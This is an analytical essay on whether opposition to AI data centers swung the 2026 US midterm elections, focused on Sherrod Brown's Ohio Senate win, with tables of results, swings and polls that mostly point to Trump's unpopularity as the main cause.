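Some officials seemed to care more about building AI quickly than about whether voters liked it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" in a post quoted by Jewish World Review. He cited new developments in China and argued that other countries would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". Trump called data centers "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Someone who believed that might accept losing a Senate seat to get them built.

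Trump's permission for Republicans to oppose data centers also fits this account. Candidates could protect themselves by disagreeing with him while federal agencies kept speeding up permits. NPR's *Trump's pro-data center stance is putting pressure on Republicans ahead of midterms* (2026) described candidates of both parties trying to match public opinion while Trump took a different approach. Letting Republicans disagree was a fairly sensible strategy if the White House wanted to keep both its policy and its majority.

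But Trump said data centers would become popular, rather than presenting them as a sacrifice his party should make. His insults are also hard to explain as strategy, since calling towns backwards made the policy more damaging to Republicans without getting anything built.

The strategy would have been risky even if the White House cared only about construction. The Republican committee had warned that a defeat for Jon Husted could scare politicians everywhere away from data centers. The White House would therefore still have had a reason to care about the election, unless it thought the issue would move few votes.

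The White House could reasonably have thought so. In a June Quinnipiac poll, about four in ten voters named AI data centers as important in deciding their House vote, Fortune reported, but the cost of living mattered more to people. After the election, Buchanan said that AI had come last among the issues driving people's votes, at 1%. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Quinnipiac apparently let people name several issues, while people asked what drove their vote have to choose.

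Local politicians had more reason to worry. In Independence, Missouri, the city council voted 5–4 to approve a data center for the company Nebius, with generous tax rebates. Two of the five who voted for it were up for reelection in 2026, and both lost their primaries. On 1 September, 68% of voters chose to remove a third, John Perkins, in a recall election. A recall over a data center is much closer to a vote on the issue itself than a Senate race is. It also involves officials who approved a project in the voters' own town, which no senator had done.

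### Trump's supporters and the other issues

One reply to Kondik is that Trump correctly judged what his own supporters wanted, since 53% of MAGA Republicans in the ABC poll supported building more data centers. But if MAGA Republicans are about a sixth of all adults, those who supported construction were only about 9% of the public. Most of them would presumably have voted Republican whatever Trump said about data centers, so pleasing them would have won few extra votes.

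Despite their support, candidates from Trump's movement ran against data centers over the summer. Clifford Young, who heads public affairs polling at Ipsos, was not surprised. He told Bloomberg, in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast, that Republicans now tended to be "more anti-establishment" than Democrats, which made attacking data centers easy. A voter could like Trump for fighting the establishment and also see a technology company with a tax break as part of that establishment.

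The administration's case on jobs and China defends the policy but doesn't show that the White House read the public correctly. If it is right, the country needs the data centers whatever the public thinks of them, and the White House deserves credit for holding to an unpopular policy.

Other analysts thought other factors would decide the election. Cupp, writing about how much attention AI was getting, still noted that most voters named affordability as their biggest concern. Kondik's explanation of the Senate races also went beyond data centers. On CNN on 2 November, the eve of the vote, he gave Democrats a reasonable chance of at least 53 seats and pointed to Trump's falling popularity and the strength of some Democratic candidates, according to Raw Story's *'Kind of crazy'* (2026). He said he had kept waiting for Republicans to show "signs of life" in states they usually dominate.

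The final New York Times/Siena polls had Democrats ahead in every Midwestern Senate race, including in states where nobody had called a senator the face of data centers. So even if the White House misread the public on data centers, it could have lost most of those votes over other issues.

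## What the election results show

Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by 5.3 points, and Abdul El-Sayed kept Michigan's for the Democrats by 7.1. Nationally, Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives beat Republicans by 14 points, which is enough to explain both Senate results without data centers. The issue may well have added to Brown's margin, but it would have decided the race only if it made about 125,000 Ohioans switch from Jon Husted to Brown, which the polls and results make unlikely.

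### The final count

| Race | Democrat | Republican | Democratic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, Ohio | Brown, 2,354,302 (50.2%) | Husted, 2,104,029 (44.9%) | 5.3 |
| US Senate, Michigan | El-Sayed, 2,521,908 (52.6%) | Rogers, 2,180,444 (45.4%) | 7.1 |
| Governor, Ohio | Acton, 2,460,474 (52.6%) | Ramaswamy, 2,065,047 (44.1%) | 8.4 |
| Governor, Michigan | Benson, 2,615,251 (54.6%) | James, 2,094,566 (43.7%) | 10.9 |

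(The margins come from unrounded percentages.)

The VW Independent's *Election results officially certified by Secretary of State* (2026) reports that Ohio certified its results on 4 December, with turnout at 59.2% of registered voters. A recount in Lucas County found more than 2,500 missing votes, which reversed the result of a state House race but equal only about 1% of Brown's lead of 250,273. The Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026) reports that Michigan certified its results on 23 November, with a midterm record of more than 4.8 million votes.

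The Ohio Senate race looked much closer on election night. Stevenson (2026), in *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, reported Brown ahead by 48.5% to 46.6% with an estimated 88% of the vote counted. For his lead to grow from 1.9 points to 5.3, the remaining votes must have favored him by about 30 points.

Democrats and the two independents who side with them will have 56 Senate seats, up from 47, and Democrats won at least 260 of the 435 House seats. Republicans needed 50 Senate seats to keep control and fell six short. Democrats would have taken the Senate even without Ohio and Michigan. Their six closest wins were in Mississippi (0.8 points), Iowa (4.2), Alaska (4.4), South Carolina (4.5), Ohio (5.3) and Kansas (5.4). To decide control of the Senate, an issue would have had to move the margin by about 5 points in several states, and a small effect could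 have changed the winner only in Mississippi.

### How far Ohio swung

Brown lost to Bernie Moreno in 2024 by 50.1% to 46.5%. With the final figures, the swing to Brown is

(50.2 − 44.9) − (46.5 − 50.1) = 5.3 + 3.6 = 8.9 points

The election-night count would have given only 5.5. Brown's share rose by 3.7 points, while the Republican share fell by 5.2 and minor candidates gained the other 1.5.

If data centers helped Brown a lot, Ohio would probably have swung more than places where the issue mattered less. If it didn't, that would suggest the national mood was enough to elect him.

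| Contest | 2024 margin | 2026 margin | Swing to Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, Ohio | R +3.6 | D +5.3 | 8.9 |
| US Senate, Michigan | D +0.3 | D +7.1 | 6.8 |
| US House, whole country | R +2.6 | D +14.2 | 16.8 |
| US House, Ohio | R +13.1 | D +3.1 | 16.2 |
| US House, Michigan | R +0.8 | D +8.9 | 9.7 |

Brown's swing was about half the national swing in House races. It was also much smaller than the swing in Ohio's House races, which the same voters decided on the same day. On this comparison, Brown had no extra swing that could be attributed to data centers.

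The comparison is somewhat unfair to Brown, though. He lost in 2024 by 7.6 points less than Kamala Harris did in Ohio, so many Trump voters must already have backed him and could not swing to him again. House Democrats had far more of these voters still to win. House totals also depend on how many seats a party leaves uncontested and who runs in the others.

Michigan's Senate race is a closer match to Ohio's. Mike Rogers was the Republican nominee in both 2024 and 2026, and both 2026 nominees criticized data centers, so voters had less reason than in Ohio to switch parties over the issue. Ohio's swing was 2.1 points larger than Michigan's, which is a reasonable starting point for arguing that data centers contributed to Brown's win.

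But Ohio also moved 6.5 points further than Michigan in House races, so it was probably shifting faster for reasons unrelated to Husted's record. The candidates also differed. Brown was a well-known former senator, while El-Sayed was a newcomer whose party had nominated Elissa Slotkin in 2024. Depending on the comparison, data centers could appear to have helped Brown by 2 points or not at all.

Turnout makes swings even harder to interpret. El-Sayed won by 7.1 points with about 191,000 fewer votes than Slotkin received when she won by 0.3. Rogers received about 513,000 fewer votes in the second election than in the first. The whole Michigan swing could have happened without anyone changing sides, if that many supporters of each party had stayed home. Some people surely did switch, but it's impossible to tell from the totals how many switched and how many didn't vote.

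The same caution applies to Michigan's 7th District, where William Lawrence wanted a national moratorium and Tom Barrett did not. Michigan's statewide House vote moved almost 10 points toward the Democrats, and its delegation went from six Democrats and seven Republicans to nine Democrats and four Republicans. One district's result would be evidence about data centers only if it differed greatly from the statewide shift.

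### The rest of the Ohio ballot

Ohio held six partisan statewide races for executive offices and the Senate that day. Nearly the same people voted in all six, so comparing them avoids the turnout problem.

| Office | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Amy Acton | D +8.4 |
| US Senate | Sherrod Brown | D +5.3 |
| Secretary of state | Allison Russo | D +4.0 |
| Treasurer | Seth Walsh | D +1.6 |
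| Attorney general | John Kulewicz | D +1.2 |
| Auditor | Frank LaRose | R +1.0 |

In the four less prominent races, Democrats led by an average of 1.4 points. This is a rough measure of how an ordinary Democrat would have done in Ohio in 2026, and Brown did 3.9 points better. That difference reflects everything that set the Senate race apart, including Brown's long career, Husted's weaknesses as a candidate, the heavy spending and the data center ads. Unless something else lost Brown votes, the effect of data centers was probably smaller than 3.9 points, and therefore smaller than his winning margin.

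Brown could have lost votes for other reasons. Outside groups spent more than $200 million supporting Husted and about $97 million supporting Brown. Brown's advantage over other Democrats was smaller than in 2024, but it might have shrunk even more without the data center ads. The results are consistent with that explanation but provide no particular evidence for it.

Acton won by 3.1 points more than Brown did, although her opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had promised to halt data center construction until the legislature protected residents. Brown's opponent, Husted, had promised nothing as drastic. If data centers had been a major cause of Republican defeats in Ohio, Ramaswamy's promise should have helped him somewhat. But many voters may not have believed him, or may have disliked him for other reasons.

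The results in Michigan were even odder. Jocelyn Benson had faced repeated questions about her husband's job with a data center developer, but she won by 3.8 points more than El-Sayed, who had campaigned against the Saline project. Her husband's job can hardly have helped her, but it apparently didn't hurt her enough to offset her other advantages.

The geographic results also provide little evidence of a large effect. Brown carried eight of Ohio's 15 congressional districts, the same eight that elected Democrats to the House. He won seven counties that he had lost in 2024. One of them, Delaware, is next to Columbus, where many of the state's data centers are. The other six (Erie, Lake, Mahoning, Portage, Trumbull and Wood) are in the north. Counties that change sides are mostly ones that were already close, so this list is a poor guide to where Brown gained most.

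A comparison of precincts would be a better test. A researcher could take the precincts near a proposed data center, match them with others that had similar voting histories, incomes and population growth, and calculate

(2026 margin − 2024 margin) near projects − (2026 margin − 2024 margin) in matched precincts

If, for example, Brown's margin improved by 12 points near the projects and 9 points in the matched precincts, the 3-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of living near a project. This estimate would leave out part of the issue's influence, because Brown's ads reached people statewide and could have moved votes in both groups. Companies also choose sites for reasons that may be related to politics, such as cheap land or a welcoming county government.

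### Other Republican Senate seats

Ohio's Senate race was one of the few with heavy spending on ads that mentioned data centers, so the Republican decline in other states is a rough guide to what could happen when the issue gets less attention. The table gives the Republican vote share in several seats the party was defending.

| State | Previous election | Republican share then | Republican share in 2026 | Change |
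|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2020 | 53.5% | 43.0% | −10.5 |
| North Carolina | 2020 | 48.7% | 39.1% | −9.6 |
| Ohio | 2022 | 53.0% | 44.9% | −8.1 |
| Kansas | 2020 | 53.2% | 45.8% | −7.4 |
| Florida | 2022 | 57.7% | 50.9% | −6.8 |
| Mississippi | 2020 | 54.1% | 48.5% | −5.6 |
| Iowa | 2020 | 51.7% | 46.3% | −5.4 |
| Ohio | 2024 | 50.1% | 44.9% | −5.2 |
| Maine | 2020 | 51.0% | 47.1% | −3.9 |

Ohio appears twice because Vance won this seat in 2022 and Moreno beat Brown for the other one in 2024. The average drop across the seven other states was 7.0 points, which is between the two Ohio figures, so Husted did about as badly as Republican Senate candidates generally.

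Florida may be the most useful comparison. Like Ohio, it had a special election for the rest of a term that a Republican had won in 2022, with an appointed Republican, Ashley Moody, defending the seat. The Republican share fell 1.3 points less in Florida than in Ohio. Moody won and Husted lost mainly because Republicans had started from a higher share in Florida.

None of these states is a perfect control. In Texas, for example, James Talarico and Ken Paxton argued about data centers, and in several states the previous election had been against an unusually strong or weak opponent. But anyone who believes Husted lost 5 points because of data centers would have to explain why he would otherwise have done much better than most of his colleagues.

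### Polls before and after the ads

Brown's first data center ad came out in July, so comparing polls from before and after that month might show whether the campaign worked. Seven pollsters asked about the race in both periods.

| Pollster | Before the ads | After the ads began |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Brown +8 (May–June) | Brown +8 (August), Brown +7 (October) |
| Tulchin Research | Brown +4 (June) | Brown +4 (July–August) |
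| New York Times/Siena | Husted +3 (June) | Brown +3 (September–October), Brown +5 (October–November) |
| Bowling Green State University | Husted +3 (April) | Brown +3 (September), Brown +6 (September–October) |
| Echelon Insights | Husted +6 (April) | Tied (October) |
| Quantus Insights | Husted +2 (March) | Tied or Brown +1 (September, two versions) |
| Emerson College | Husted +3 (December 2025) | Husted +2 (October–November) |

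Fox and the Democratic firm Tulchin found almost no change. Siena and Bowling Green found a shift of 8 or 9 points toward Brown. Across all seven pollsters, the average movement from the first poll to the last was about 4 points.

Chance could account for much of the disagreement. Siena interviewed 601 voters in June and 717 at the end of the campaign. With samples of that size, the change in the lead between the two polls has a margin of error of more than 12 points. Bowling Green and Emerson interviewed registered voters the first time and likely voters later, which can change the lead even if no one changes their mind.

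Even a real shift of 4 points could have had other causes. Trump imposed double-digit tariffs on 24 July, within about three weeks of Brown's first data center ad, so any change after July might be a response to either. Prices and the Iran war were also in the news throughout.

The race was competitive well before the ads. Lotz (2026) reports in *Democrat Sherrod Brown secures comeback win in Ohio Senate race* that the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, moved Ohio from leaning Republican to a toss-up in April.

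### What voters told pollsters

The best-known post-election figure on AI comes from Brent Buchanan, who said AI was the main issue for 1% of voters. If the same share held in Ohio, that would be about 47,000 people. Many of them were probably Democrats already, but even if all of them had switched from Husted to Brown, the margin would have moved by 2 points, and Brown would still have won without them.

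That 1% probably understates how much data centers mattered to voters, because some who chose the cost of living will have been thinking of their electricity bills. An issue can also change a person's vote even if they would name another issue as more important.

Husted's lead of 250,273 votes would have disappeared if 125,137 of his supporters, or 2.7% of everyone who voted, had switched to Brown, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. It would also have disappeared if twice as many Husted supporters had stayed home.

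A survey of Ohio voters that CNN published helps to show where those people could have come from:

- **Trump voters from 2024.** They made up 49% of the electorate, and 10% of them voted for Brown.
- **Harris voters from 2024.** They made up 43%, and only 1% voted for Husted.
- **People who did not vote in 2024.** They made up 4%, and 71% of them voted for Brown.

Trump voters who chose Brown made up about 4.9% of the electorate, or 230,000 people. This group is the most likely to include people who would otherwise have voted for Husted. If all the switchers came from it, more than half of the group would have had to choose Brown because of data centers. That seems unlikely, because Brown had already won over many Trump supporters in 2024, when nobody was running ads about data centers.

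The survey also gives some idea of how much turnout mattered. Trump won Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024, but the 2026 voters surveyed said they had backed him by only 6. Part of that gap may be misreporting, since some people don't like to admit voting for a president who has become unpopular. If most of the gap is real, a large part of Brown's 8.9-point swing came from Trump voters who stayed home.

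Opinion of Trump predicted people's votes very well. Among the 57% who disapproved of how he was doing his job, 85% chose Brown and 10% chose Husted. Among the 41% who approved, 93% chose Husted. These figures overstate Trump's influence because most Democrats would have disapproved of him and voted for Brown in any year. Still, few voters in the survey departed from this pattern.

The gap between opinion and voting was especially clear among rural voters. In the October poll, 78% of them nationwide opposed a local data center. In Ohio, they made up 39% of the electorate and voted for Husted by 60% to 35%. Brown may have gained among them since 2024, but most rural Ohioans who disliked data centers apparently still voted for Husted, whom Brown had called the face of data centers. Voters aged 65 and over, another group in which most people opposed a local data center, preferred Husted by 15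 points.

### Votes on data centers themselves

People vote differently when a data center is the only issue. More than 86% of voters backed the ban in Monterey Park, California, and 68% backed the recall of John Perkins in Independence, Missouri.

These margins are similar to or larger than the 72% who opposed a local data center in the October poll, so the poll was a fairly good guide to how people vote on data centers when nothing else is at stake. It was a poor guide to a Senate race, because Republicans in Ohio who wanted to punish Husted had to help the Democrats take the Senate. Republicans in Monterey Park could vote for the ban without voting against their party.

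Direct votes have their own bias, because they happen in places where a project has already made people angry enough to collect signatures, and opponents have more reason than anyone else to turn out. A statewide vote would probably be closer. Ohio may hold one in 2027 if the campaign for a moratorium gets enough signatures.

### Competing explanations

The strongest statement that data centers were hurting Husted came from his own party's Senate committee, which told AI companies in August that Brown's attacks were working. Lotz cited the warning again in reporting Brown's win. Republicans spent more than $200 million on advertising to defend the seat. Zuckerman and Tobias (2026), in *Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown makes comeback with Senate win*, judged that affordability and the expansion of data centers had both "played heavily" in the campaign. The candidates certainly talked about both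 issues a lot, but that doesn't show that either issue decided people's votes.

David Niven, a University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Stevenson before the election that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted." Niven thought Trump had squandered Republicans' usual advantage in Ohio, and that the state was very competitive whenever people voted on the economy. He also argued that Ohioans had become much more Republican over the previous dozen years without becoming equally conservative, which left room for a candidate who could persuade them he was on their side.

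Niven had said earlier that attacking data centers would win Brown votes, and the two views are compatible. Even if a president's unpopularity makes voters willing to leave his party, an opposing candidate still has to give them a reason to switch. Husted's tax breaks for technology companies would have suited Brown's usual message about working people and big corporations, though Brown could probably have used another example if data centers had not been available.

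Other accounts also centered on Trump. CBS News' *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026) attributed the Democrats' opportunity in Ohio to his falling popularity over the Iran war and high fuel and living costs. National Journal's *Ten ways Trump made the midterms worse for the GOP* (2026) blamed the defeat almost entirely on Trump, emphasizing the war and the July tariffs. Republican pollster Whit Ayres told the magazine that it was "truly historically unique".

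Trump can account for Democratic gains in Kansas, Mississippi and Maine as well as in Ohio, but data centers can't easily explain why Republicans had similar losses in states where candidates spent much less on the issue. Trump alone is still too simple an explanation, since the president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, similarly concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the results from Monterey Park and Independence, and it does not rule out a small effect in the Senate races.

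Four Republicans, Husted, Rogers, Ramaswamy and Paxton, had become more critical of data centers by August, and all four lost, Paxton by 12 points. They might have lost by more if they had kept defending the industry. Even if the change gained them a point or two, that would not have been enough in a year this bad for their party.

### AI campaign groups and the new Congress

The AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, and groups that wanted stricter safety rules also backed candidates. According to Transformer, the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. These groups' win rates are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI, because a group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well whatever issue it promoted, and a group can also raise its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Members of Congress may draw a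 stronger lesson than the evidence supports, particularly if they had feared the industry's money.

In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expected AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Democrats will control the committees in both chambers from January 2027, so they can question technology companies and administration officials about data centers without needing Republican votes.

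Passing a law will be harder. Transformer said strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it. Most bills also need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans. All 53 Republican senators voted in September to begin debate on Husted's ratepayer bill, which Democrats blocked as too weak. Brown will be among the senators deciding whether to settle for a similar bill.
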